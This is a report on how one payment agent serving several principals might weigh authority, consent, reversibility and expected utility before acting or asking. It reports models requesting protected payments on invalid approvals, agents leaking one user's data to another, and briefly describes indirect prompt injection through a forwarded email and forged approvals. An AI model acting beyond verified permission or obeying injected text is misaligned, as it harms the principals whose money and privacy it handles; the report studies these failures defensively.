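# How one AI agent should adjust its autonomy for several people with different stakes

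## Background: one agent, several people, different stakes

An AI agent is software that gives a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, tools for acting in the world. It can search a mailbox, edit a file or pay a bill. The more it does without checking first, the more useful it is, and the more damage it can do by mistake. Most discussion of this trade-off is about one person who gives the instructions and lives with the results. But one agent may work for several people, who differ in how much a mistake would harm them, whether anyone could undo it, how they regard risk and what they have agreed to. Researchers have written little directly on how such an agent should adjust its independence to each of them. The closest work is in decision theory, ethics, the law of agency and recent experiments with language models.

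Suppose a company offers an agent that reads invoices, compares them with past bills and pays them. Ana, Ben and Carol all use it. Ana has ample savings. Ben spends nearly all of his monthly pay on rent and food. Carol handles the money of a small charity whose rules require two signatures on every payment. Each of them receives an invoice for $300, and the agent has good but not conclusive evidence that all three invoices are genuine. The agent probably shouldn't make the same decision for all three people.

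### Who is who

This report takes the term "principals" from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a document that the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. Principals are those whose instructions the model should give weight to and for whom it should act. Ana and Ben are principals. In Carol's case the principal is the charity, and Carol is one of the people who may speak for it.

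The company that offers the payment agent is the operator, meaning the business or developer that deploys an agent and sets the terms on which users may instruct it. Anthropic counts itself and operators among the principals, and generally gives both more trust than it gives users. A role depends on someone's place in the conversation, so a developer who builds an app and then uses it can be both operator and user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly distinguishes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and its "developer" is roughly the operator here.

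Ben's landlord is a counterparty, someone the agent deals with on a principal's behalf but does not represent. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which the model should be honest and considerate towards the other side without arguing that side's case. The agent should treat an invoice that demands payment within 24 hours as information to weigh, not as an instruction it must follow. The families who depend on Carol's charity are third parties. They never deal with the agent and cannot authorise anything, but their interests still count because a lost payment could hurt them.

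### What autonomy means

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which grows with the tools an agent has. A program that runs calculations in the background all day has little agency but a lot of autonomy. An agent that can access all of Ana's accounts but must consult her before each step is the reverse. Developers can therefore choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and a more capable model does not automatically call for more.

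Feng and colleagues describe five levels by the role that remains for the user. Applied to Ana's bills, they come out roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens with the bills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Ana decides what to pay and when; the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Ana and the agent divide the work, and Ana can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the payments, asking Ana for her preferences along the way |
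| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs sign-off on something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays; Ana can read the log or switch the whole thing off |

In this table, "operator" means a user who personally directs the work, but everywhere else below it means the business that deploys the agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied the scale to 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found that most covered a range of levels. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5, while agents that businesses had deployed in their own workflows often ran at 3 to 5. Some browser agents that otherwise worked alone still stopped for logins and payments. It therefore makes more sense to rate autonomy for each kind of action than for a whole product, based on how much of that action the agent does without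 first getting a person's approval.

Level 4 also raises the question, which Feng and colleagues leave open, of how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. With several principals, the answer may differ from person to person. A $300 payment is consequential for Ben but hardly so for Ana. The agent therefore needs a caution level for each principal and each kind of action, which sets how sure it must be before it acts without asking.

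### Four differences that are easy to run together

"Ben needs more caution than Ana" sounds like one fact. It could rest on any of four, and they call for different remedies.

The most obvious difference is the size of the loss, measured by its effect on the person. If the invoice is false, Ana is $300 poorer and may not notice for a month, while Ben misses his rent. The charity loses money that donors gave for a purpose, and Carol has to explain where it went.

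Reversibility concerns how likely it is that someone can undo the payment, and how difficult or expensive that would be. An electricity company will usually credit an overpayment to the next bill, whereas money sent to a fraudster is probably gone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies an agent's actions separately by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a wrong one does. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people deciding what to permit cared about whether they could undo an action, as well as about its risk and scope. Reversibility also depends on the person affected. A refund that takes three weeks would fully compensate Ana, but it would reach Ben after his rent was due.

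People also differ in risk attitude, which is how much weight they give to bad outcomes compared with good ones, apart from how likely and how large those outcomes are. Observers can easily misjudge it. Ben's tight budget makes a given loss worse for him, and that alone can justify caution, but it does not show that he is timid by temperament. Someone with the same budget might gladly accept an occasional wrong payment in return for never thinking about bills again. Ana might hate errors of any size, despite her savings.

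Consent differs from the other three. It is a principal's informed, limited and revocable agreement that the agent may take a kind of action. For example, Ana has told the agent to pay all routine bills, while Ben has agreed to this for rent and electricity but not for payments to anyone new. Carol cannot give such an agreement alone, because the charity's rules require a second signature. Even if the agent were certain that the charity's invoice was genuine, that the amount was trivial and that the supplier would refund it tomorrow, it would still lack permission to pay.

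### Why one setting for everybody fails

Many systems nonetheless apply one policy to all their users. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a thoughtful example, a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project directories without asking. It must ask before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because a stray write there could change the agent's own permissions. These defaults vary by action but are the same for every user, which may be enough for scientists working on their own project files.

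Payments leave less room for error. Suppose the operator lets the agent pay anything under $500 without asking. Ana still gets prompts about larger bills that she would happily leave to the agent, while Ben can lose his rent money to a false $300 invoice. A $100 limit would protect Ben better but interrupt Ana more. No limit above zero works for Carol, because even a $20 payment needs two signatures. An agent that always asks would still get this wrong if it asked only Carol. No single limit therefore suits all three customers.

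Michael and Roesner (2026) make the same point about privacy in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and too loose for someone who never wants to share them.

Frequent prompts make people less careful about what they approve, so an operator who chooses the most cautious setting risks more than annoyance. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users who faced too many prompts granted more than they should have, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes users who click "approve" by reflex. If the agent asks Ben about every bus ticket, he may well approve the false invoice too. This is the danger of over-asking, which means seeking approval when the interruption harms the principal more than the mistakes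 it prevents would.

A single rule for all users is easy to explain and audit. Michael and Roesner also point out that a customer service agent cannot let each user's wishes determine that user's permissions, because a malicious user could then turn the agent against others. A common minimum is therefore reasonable, but problems arise when the operator provides nothing beyond it.

People can already adjust the settings themselves to some extent. But when Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, they found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little control over. In OpenAI's Codex, for instance, a user could switch the reviewer on for every tool in a session but not for selected ones. People's needs also change, so the level of autonomy Ana chose in her first week may not suit her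 in her tenth. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study in which experienced users of a coding agent approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted the agent more often.

### Three arrangements

What can go wrong depends on how the agent's principals are connected. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve or affect more than one person. The routes it identifies include close matches for the three arrangements that matter here.

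In the example so far, Ana, Ben and Carol hold **separate accounts** with one agent. Most decisions then affect only one principal, so in principle the agent can give each person exactly the treatment that suits them. The danger is that something from one person's account leaks into another's. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which two users ran the same application in separate sessions, over a shared store of temporary data that did not distinguish between them. That case concerned information, but a standing permission could presumably leak in the same way, so that the agent pays a new supplier from Ben's account because Ana once said it could. Only three of the 58 studies deal with shared infrastructure of this kind, so the arrangement closest to the running example has the least research behind it.

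In a **shared workspace or joint account**, one action can affect two or more principals. If Ana and Ben rent a flat together and pay the bills from a joint account, the agent has to know which of them is speaking, whether one person's approval is enough for a payment, and whose caution level applies to money that belongs to both. Chen and colleagues found reports of assistants that attached one person's history to another, and of assistants that followed the instruction of the person with less authority. The agent may also expose private information, for example by putting a helpful note about Ben's overdraft where Ana can read it.

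In the remaining arrangement, **the agent represents one person to another**. Ben, the principal, might ask it to persuade the landlord, the counterparty, to accept the rent a week late. The worry is that the agent will fail to stay loyal to Ben under pressure. The review includes cases where a counterparty pushed an agent into revealing its principal's negotiating limits or making concessions. The opposite fault would be to deceive the landlord for Ben's benefit. Arrangements can also overlap. If the landlord were a customer of the same payment company, one agent could hold the private limits of both sides.

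Researchers have documented more risks than they have addressed. Of the 118 instances of risk that Chen and colleagues extracted, 94 were supported by a study's own empirical evidence, but only 32 came with a response that anyone had built or tested.

### The single-user assumption

Much of this difficulty comes from how developers build language models. Chen and colleagues use the term "single-user assumption" for organising an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the format of conversations and the training goal.

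A chat model receives its input as a sequence of messages, each with a role, typically "system" for standing instructions, "assistant" or "user". When several people take part, software usually puts each person's name before their words and passes everything to the model under the single user role. The names remain in the text, but the message structure doesn't distinguish between people who have different rights.

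Training has a similar effect on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as a single score, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Ana and Ben might judge the same unprompted payment differently, and one score cannot record both judgements. In Yang and colleagues' formal version of the contrast, with one principal, every action *a* has one utility, *u*(*a*), and the agent should choose the action with the highest. With several, each user *i* has a separate utility function *U*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the best action for one user may be bad for another. "The best action" is then undefined until someone supplies rules for how to weigh the users and what each may demand or see.

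A model may still be able to treat people differently, because it can read their names and any description of Ben's circumstances that the operator includes. Yang and colleagues found some of this ability in current models, although it weakened when users' instructions conflicted. They fixed in advance how much each user counts in their tests, and left to future work the harder case in which these weights vary with the person and the task.

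More immediately for Carol, the flattened format could let someone forge an approval. Suppose the charity's treasurer must give the second signature, and the approval reaches the agent as a line of text with the treasurer's name in front of it. If the software allows names inside ordinary messages, Carol or whoever sent the invoice could have typed that line.

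## Establishing who may authorise what, and keeping permissions separate

If anyone who can write into a conversation can type the treasurer's name, that name proves nothing about what the treasurer wants. Before the agent considers stakes or risk, it needs to know whether it has permission to act at all. It can find out in four steps:

1. Identify the speaker.
2. Find that person's scope of authority, meaning the actions and resources about which they may instruct the agent.
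3. Check that the person's consent covers this particular action.
4. Record whose approval the action rests on.

The order matters. An accurate list of what Carol may do is useless if the agent has mistaken someone else for Carol.

### Identifying the speaker

Agents sometimes accept flimsy evidence of identity. The scoping review by Chen and colleagues includes reports of personal agents that took superficial cues as proof that they were dealing with their owner, and of voice assistants that confused two people with similar voices, so that a bystander's words could change a request already under way. An agent should not move Ben's money just because a message begins "Ben here, on a new phone".

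Logins solve only part of the problem. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, points out that common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 assume a predictable program with a single authenticated person or machine behind it. If Ana and Ben leave a shared workspace open on the kitchen tablet, the login shows who opened the session but not who typed the latest message. For a payment, the operator could ask each of them to confirm on their own phone. Its software could then attach the confirmed identity to the message in a field that nobody can fill in by typing.

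The agent also has to distinguish speakers from the material they bring. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution counts only Anthropic, operators and users as principals. It excludes other people, other AI agents and "conversational inputs", which include documents, search results and tool outputs. The rule about the invoice that demands payment within 24 hours therefore applies to all of these inputs.

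Suppose Ben forwards an email that asks him to send this month's rent to a new account. Ben is a principal, but forwarding the email doesn't make its author one. The agent should consider the email's request when working out what Ben wants, and should also consider that a sudden change of bank details is a familiar sign of fraud. If the agent just obeyed the email, anyone who could get an email to Ben would gain his authority over his money. Security specialists call this attack an indirect prompt injection. The same rule applies to subagents. Anthropic classes whatever a subagent returns as a conversational input, so if a subagent reports that the treasurer has approved a payment, the payment agent still has to check.

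Sometimes the agent can't establish who wrote an instruction. If part of a user's message is presented as coming from the operator but is unverified, Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of giving it more trust than a user would get, but less wary of instructions to be more cautious. By analogy, an unverified note in the treasurer's name should never release the charity's payment, though it could justify a pause while the agent contacts the treasurer. The pause should be short, because a false request to wait could also do harm, such as making Ben's rent late.

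### Finding what that person may decide

Even when the agent knows it is dealing with Carol, it still doesn't know whether she alone can order a payment. The operator has to supply much of the answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators can change or restrict what Claude does by default. They can also let users make such changes or stop them from doing so, but they cannot give users more permission than operators have, or take away certain protections that users are entitled to. The payment company could therefore let Ana raise her own spending limit while preventing Carol from switching off the charity's two-signature rule.

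The constitution's section on principals has no rule for ranking several users whose authority differs. Carol and the treasurer are both users, and so are Ana and Ben on a joint account. An operator could fill the gap with its general power to expand or restrict users' permissions, for example by telling the agent that Carol may prepare payments and the treasurer may approve them. Without such a statement, the agent has to guess at the charity's internal rules. (What it should do when two entitled people disagree is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

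The law of agency governs when one person can bind another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US common law that courts often consult, usefully separates actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done towards it, that the principal wants it to act in this way. A person has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the person may act for the principal.

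Carol is herself an agent of the charity in this legal sense. If she tells the payment agent that she can sign for both officers, her statement alone creates neither kind of authority, because the permission has to come from the charity. The payment agent should look for something the charity has done, such as filing a list of signatories with the operator.

The distinction also matters when somebody withdraws permission. Suppose Ben has told his electricity company that the agent handles his account, and he later tells the agent to stop. That ends the agent's actual authority, but under the *Restatement* it doesn't by itself end the agent's apparent authority, and the company may go on accepting changes the agent makes. The agent therefore can't infer Ben's permission from the company's willingness to deal with it. The operator should cancel any access that Ben gave the agent and help him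 notify the company. The *Restatement*'s rules are only a guide to design here, because one of its comments treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

### Joint powers and Carol's two signatures

Lawyers also have terms for authority that several people share. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, someone can appoint several attorneys to make decisions for them. Attorneys who act "jointly" must all agree, while those who act "jointly and severally" can decide together or alone. The person appointing them can also require joint decisions on some matters, such as selling a house, and let them act jointly and severally on others, such as paying bills. If the document doesn't specify, the attorneys must act jointly.

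Carol and the treasurer must approve the charity's payments jointly. Ana and Ben might hold power over their account jointly and severally for groceries, so that either can approve them alone, but jointly for anything above $1,000. The Act's presumption also suggests that, by default, an agent should ask both approvers when the operator has named two without recording how they share the power.

When a power is held jointly, one person's absence can block its use. If the treasurer is in hospital, the supplier has to wait. The charity can prepare for this by naming a substitute, but the agent shouldn't appoint one itself or accept a second approval from Carol in place of the treasurer's.

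*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) formalises these arrangements by giving each participant an "authority signature", which describes the operations and binding decisions open to that participant, the resources they apply to and any approvals they depend on. In the paper's banking example, a case handler with direct access to payments, a case handler who can only request payments and a reviewer who can only approve them each have a different signature.

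The framework then takes an outcome *x*, such as a completed payment, and looks for the smallest groups that can bring it about. A group qualifies if its members can produce the outcome together but could not do so if any one of them dropped out. If *M*(*x*) is the collection of these groups, the least participation the outcome requires is *m*(*x*) = min |*S*|, taken over every group *S* in *M*(*x*). Applied to the running example, and counting only the people whose approval matters, the groups are as follows:

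| Account | Groups in *M*(*x*) | *m*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own | {Ana} | 1 |
| Ana and Ben's, jointly and severally | {Ana}, {Ben} | 1 |
| The charity's, with two named signatories | {Carol, treasurer} | 2 |
| The charity's, if any two of three officers could sign | {Carol, treasurer}, {Carol, chair}, {treasurer, chair} | 2 |

The minimum covers every route the system allows, so one unguarded route can lower it. Chen, Jing and colleagues found examples when they checked 13 configurations of three coding agents against a list of 599 outcomes. In OpenCode's planning mode, the main agent could not use the ordinary file editor, but it could still run commands that changed files. Planning mode therefore allowed the same 537 outcomes as normal mode, and a single participant could produce each of them. A screen that collects two signatures gives Carol little protection if the agent can also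 pay with a card saved in the charity's browser.

Counting participants is not enough either. In Gemini CLI, another of the coding agents, most outcomes required more participants when a second AI model was switched on as a reviewer. But the charity's rules require the treasurer, so adding a reviewing model would not satisfy them. An extra copy of the agent that can pay on its own doesn't help either, because it is just another holder of the same power. Chen, Jing and colleagues call this replication and distinguish it from separation, in which the new participant's agreement is necessary.

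### Checking that consent covers the action

Ben has the authority to make any decision about his own account, but he has consented only to the agent making automatic payments for rent and electricity. An agent that confuses authority with consent will treat his ownership of the account as permission to spend from it.

An agent should treat consent as valid only if it is informed, specific, current and revocable. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets a similar standard for the use of personal data, requiring consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. The regulation doesn't determine whether a payment is authorised, but its tests adapt well to that question.

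Ben's consent is informed if he knew what he was agreeing to. A prompt that reads "Allow the payment tool?" omits the amount, the recipient and the chance of getting the money back, so his "yes" covers very little. His consent is specific if it identifies a kind of action narrowly enough to exclude others. Permission to pay the landlord $850 each month doesn't cover a new demand for $950, or $850 sent to a different account. Consent also has to be current. If Ben moves out in June, the agent shouldn't rely in July on consent he gave in January. He must also be able to withdraw consent easily before the next payment, though withdrawing it won't recover money already sent.

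Short-lived permissions help with several of these requirements. The Frontier Model Forum describes controls that let users open a tool for one task, or allow access to sensitive information only once. It considers a stricter version promising, in which the agent gets each permission when a task needs it and loses it straight afterwards. But this suits recurring jobs badly. Ben, for example, delegated his rent so that he wouldn't have to think about it every month. A reasonable compromise would be a standing consent that covers only payments to the landlord's account, caps the amount and expires with the lease.

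The agent may be fairly sure that Ben would agree to something he has never mentioned. That prediction can help the agent decide what to propose to him, but it isn't consent.

### Recording whose approval the action rests on

Suppose Carol tells the agent to go ahead with the $300 invoice, and the agent writes "invoice approved" in its notes. The next morning it reads the note, sees that the payment needs the treasurer's approval, and assumes the treasurer gave it. The agent knows the two-signature rule, but it pays the invoice because it didn't record who approved it.

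A proper record would prevent this. For the charity's invoice it might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | The charity |
| Requested by | Carol, from her own login |
| Approval rule | Carol and the treasurer, jointly |
| Approvals received | Carol, Monday 10:14; treasurer, none yet |
| Action covered | $300 to the supplier's existing account, for this invoice only |
| Valid until | Friday |

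Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, show why the agent shouldn't be the only one to check such a record. They separate the routes by which messages travel, the groups of people who can authorise an action and the participants who can ask a tool to carry it out. Their example is a $100 expense claim. An assistant may pass on an approval that it had no right to sign, and another may be able to request the payment without any power to approve it. The payment tool should accept an approval only if

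bound and fresh, and *Q* ⊆ *S* for some qualified group *Q*.

Signatures are "bound" if they refer to this exact claim, action and scope, and "fresh" if they are recent enough. *S* is the set of people whose signatures the tool has authenticated, and *Q* is a group entitled to authorise the action, here {Carol, treasurer}. If Carol signed twice, she would count once, so *S* would still lack the treasurer.

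The researchers gave four models 48 simulated tasks of this kind, including some with invalid proof of approval. In those cases, Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool rejects every invalid proof by design, so it carried out none of these requests. Newer models may make fewer bad requests, but Carol's charity shouldn't have to depend on that. The two-signature check belongs in the payment software, where a persuasive message to the agent can't remove it.

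Even a perfect signature check can't establish that the invoice is genuine. In a smaller study of 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues added an authenticated, delegated approval to claims that might be true or false. Claude Sonnet 5 became 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false, with a similar increase when it was true. The approval made the model more willing to act but no better at spotting false claims. The agent should therefore still compare the charity's invoice with past bills after both officers have signed. The signatures also have to be independent. If Carol knows the treasurer's password, one person can provide both.

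Strict approval rules can also block legitimate payments. In one of the study's tests with a rule requiring any two of three people to sign, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. This result comes from one model in an artificial setting, but it is a reason to count the legitimate payments an agent fails to make as well as the false ones it stops.

It is harder to show that an approval stays intact from the first message to the final payment. Chen and colleagues found no method in their 58 studies that had been shown to reliably stop an invalid approval from reaching a consequential action, and they note that a task can look successful even when an approval was invalid. Zhu and colleagues attempted an end-to-end test but excluded it because intermediate agents had failed to forward messages in the required form. There is good reason to check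 approvals at the point of payment, but so far little evidence about whether whole systems keep them intact.

### Keeping one person's permissions away from another's

All four steps can work for Ana and still go wrong for Ben if the agent applies her approval, memory or settings to him. In their review, Chen and colleagues screened 3,470 records and identified five pathways by which an assistant built around one user comes to involve other people. Each suggests a way for a payment permission to end up with the wrong person:

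| Pathway | What could happen with payments |
|---|---|
| Several people use one assistant | Ana raises the limit for her own purchases, and the agent applies it to Ben's |
| An assistant deals with others for its user | The landlord writes that Ben has agreed to an increase, and the agent accepts this as Ben's approval |
| Separate accounts share infrastructure | The agent saves "new suppliers are fine" without Ana's name and retrieves it while working for Ben |
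| A user's files contain information about others | The agent finds the treasurer's approval of last month's bill in Carol's mailbox and reuses it |
| Microphones or cameras pick up bystanders | Ben asks about a bill aloud, and Ana, on the phone in the same room, says "yes, pay it" |

The review can't show how often such mistakes happen, because it counts what researchers chose to study. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how well current models keep people's information apart. Its benchmark contains 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares an AI system, with tasks such as scheduling events or deciding whether a patient can leave hospital. Every fact has two labels, one for whether the task requires it and one for which users may have it. To schedule a meeting, for instance, the system needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11,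 but not that they have a medical appointment. Nobody in the scenarios is malicious, and the system can solve every task without leaking anything.

The researchers tested eight models in three arrangements, with instructions that strongly emphasised privacy. In the first, one agent with access to all the data served everybody. In the other two, each user had a separate agent, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly.

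| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used or passed on, average | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user, range across models | Required facts gathered, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 90.6–98.7% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 10.8–25.0% | 55.3–86.8% |
| Separate agents in direct contact | 19.0% | 10.2–33.6% | 44.6–69.4% |

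Gupta and colleagues assigned the 100% leakage rate rather than measuring it, because everyone talks to the same agent, which holds all the information. The other leakage rates count a fact if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be somewhat lower. Even so, between 79.6% and 100% of runs with separate agents either leaked something or missed a fact that the task required. Separation reduced leaks partly because the agents shared less information overall, including information their colleagues needed.

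Adding memory improved the agents' work but worsened leaks between users. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers gave each agent a private memory store and access to a shared one. The agents gathered 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the required facts, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. The agents sent each other fewer messages and leaked less in them, but information now reached the wrong users through the memory stores.

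When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it leaked almost no personal details unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it leaked 35.7% of the private details attached to something it needed and 42.9% of the facts that merely looked relevant to the decision. Ana's approval of a supplier looks relevant in this way when Ben gets an invoice from the same company.

The benchmark measures how information moves, and nobody in it authorises a payment, so its results don't show how often an agent misapplies consent. They do make it seem unwise to keep permissions in the same general memory as everything else. A safer design would store each permission under the account of the person who gave it and have the payment tool look it up there. The agent could still remember that Ana likes a supplier, but that memory could never count as permission to spend Ben's money. Shared memory would hold only information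 about shared matters, such as the bills for Ana and Ben's flat.

The agent also has to keep names attached to its notes when it summarises or combines them. Chen and colleagues propose linking each preference and instruction to its author throughout, and preserving the uncertainty when the author is unclear. If the payment agent finds an old note that reads "fine to pay without asking" and can't tell who said it, it should not treat the note as permission from anyone. The drawback is that the operator holds a longer and more personal record of who said what, which its users should be able to inspect and correct.

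## Deciding when to act, ask or hold back

Even when its record of approvals allows a payment, the agent still has to decide whether to check again before making it. Ana has agreed to let the agent pay her routine bills, but an invoice that looks routine can still be false. The agent can pay it, ask Ana about it or leave it alone, and any of these could prove the most expensive choice.

### Comparing the three choices

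The usual method, which comes from 1990s research on software assistants, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar. It then used expected utility to choose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

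The same comparison works for a payment. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the payment is right
- *G*, the principal's gain if it is right
- *L*, the principal's loss if it is wrong
- *c*, the cost of asking, mostly in time and attention

Holding back counts as zero. Suppose for now that the person always answers correctly and straight away.

| Choice | If the payment is right | If it is wrong | Expected value |
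|---|---|---|---|
| Act | *G* | −*L* | *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Ask | *G* − *c* | −*c* | *pG* − *c* |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting and asking have the same expected gain, *pG*, so only their downsides differ. Acting is better when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − *p*)*L*, is smaller than the burden of asking, *c*. This is the case when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*, which is the person's caution level for this kind of action.

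Asking is better than holding back when *pG* exceeds *c*. If paying a genuine bill on time saves Ana a $25 late fee and a question costs her $3, the agent should ask once *p* is above 0.12. Below that, the invoice is so likely to be false that the agent should leave it unpaid and perhaps mention it in a weekly summary.

Both conditions follow from what an answer is worth. If the agent would otherwise have paid, a reliable answer saves the person (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If it would otherwise have held back, the answer gains them *pG* on average. The answer is therefore worth the smaller amount, and the agent should ask only if the question costs less than that. If every question costs too much, the agent should act if *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*) and hold back otherwise.

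*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by having agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. The researchers tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best confidence thresholds they could tune by hand for each task. This matters to operators with many customers, because they can't hand-tune a threshold for each one.

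LookOut already allowed for differences between people by letting users tell it how much they valued each outcome or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. But its typical mistake was to open an unwanted calendar window, which takes a moment to close. A wrong payment may be much harder to reverse, so *L* needs closer examination.

### Adding reversibility

Let *D* be the damage if a mistake stands, *r* the chance of undoing it and *u* the cost of doing so. The expected loss from a wrong payment is then

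*L* = (1 − *r*)*D* + *ru*.

Suppose Ana receives a $200 invoice for a boiler service. If it is false, she has a 90% chance of getting the money back, at the cost of about $10 worth of phone calls. Her loss is 0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $10 = $29. (The formula charges her for the phone calls only when they succeed. If she makes them either way, the loss is $30.)

The chance of recovery must count only recoveries that come in time to help. If only half of such refunds would reach Ben before his rent is due, his *r* is 0.5 and his loss rises to $105.

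*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a demanding test for whether an agent's action is truly reversible: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever reverses the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A bank payment usually fails this test, because the supplier has already received the money and Ana needs someone's cooperation to get it back. A refund compensates her for the mistake but doesn't erase it, so the formula includes *u* even when the refund succeeds.

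Undoing an action for one person can also harm another. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a text file after an agent's edit, they erased what someone else had added since. If the agent miscategorises a bill in Ana and Ben's shared budget, and Ben then enters his groceries, restoring the old version would delete them, so the agent should correct its own line instead.

Estimates of *r* will often be too optimistic. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use, on a five-class scale from read-only actions to irreversible disclosures. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. About half matched the draft, 67 moved to a less reversible class, and only six moved to a more reversible one. Because there was only one reviewer, who relied on an AI model, these results are weak evidence of which ratings were correct, but they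 show how easily a first guess can miss an obstacle to recovery.

Sorting actions by reversibility also doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs of an agent under different approval rules. A rule that used their reversibility classes and tracked what the agent had read would have led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing. To ask Ana less often, the agent also needs to consider how likely it is to be wrong and how much she would lose if it were.

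### Ana, Ben and the charity

Suppose Ben receives the same $200 invoice as Ana, with the same chance of a refund, while Carol receives a $20,000 bill for the charity's new roof, payable by irrevocable transfer. The agent is 95% sure that each bill is genuine, and asking a question costs $3. The agent counts each dollar Ben loses as three, because losing a dollar hurts him more than it hurts Ana.

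| Principal | Loss if wrong, *L* | Expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L* | Caution level, 1 − *c*/*L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $29 | $1.45 | 0.897 | Act |
| Ben | $87 | $4.35 | 0.966 | Ask |
| The charity | $20,000 | $1,000 | 0.99985 | Ask |

The agent has the same evidence for Ana's payment as for Ben's, yet it should pay her bill and ask him about his. Neither result is very secure. If Ana's chance of a refund were below about 74% instead of 90%, the agent should ask her too. If Ben's refund had only an even chance of arriving in time, his expected loss would be $5.25 even without any extra weight, enough to justify asking him. An operator who lowers Ben's *r* for this reason should check that the threefold weight doesn't count the same hardship again.

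The charity's caution level allows one mistake in about 6,700 payments. To be 95% confident that the agent was that accurate, the operator would need to see about 20,000 comparable payments without an error. No small charity will ever make that many, so in practice the agent would always have to ask.

Carol's two-signature rule also requires the agent to ask, whatever the value of *p*. If the agent were 99.999% sure of the roofer's invoice, the formula would favour paying without asking, but the agent would still have to ask both Carol and the treasurer.

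Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, build this distinction into a general framework. At each moment an agent can stay silent, ask, assist (for example by drafting a payment that the user can reject) or act. Before comparing these options, it removes any that a verified record of permissions doesn't allow or that carry too high a chance of severe loss. It then picks the most valuable remaining option, and stays silent unless another is strictly better.

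The record of permissions changes only when someone verifiably gives, alters or withdraws consent, so even a confident prediction that Carol will approve a payment does not count as her approval. A large expected benefit cannot make up for a missing permission either.

The limit on severe losses matters more for Ben. Suppose his $850 rent is due overnight, just after the landlord's bank has warned customers about fraud. The agent is 98% sure that the usual account is safe, but money sent to a hijacked account could not be recovered. With the threefold weight, the expected loss is $51. If the harm of waking Ben is valued at $60, the agent should pay under the simple formula. But if the operator has also ruled out any unapproved payment with more than a 1% chance of losing Ben over $500, the agent should leave this one until he wakes up, because it has a 2% chance.

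Tang and colleagues offer the framework as a way to analyse agents and organise research on them, but don't test it as a working system. An operator would still have to choose the limits. But the framework shows that the two-signature rule shouldn't enter the calculation as a very large penalty, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh it.

### When the estimates are wrong

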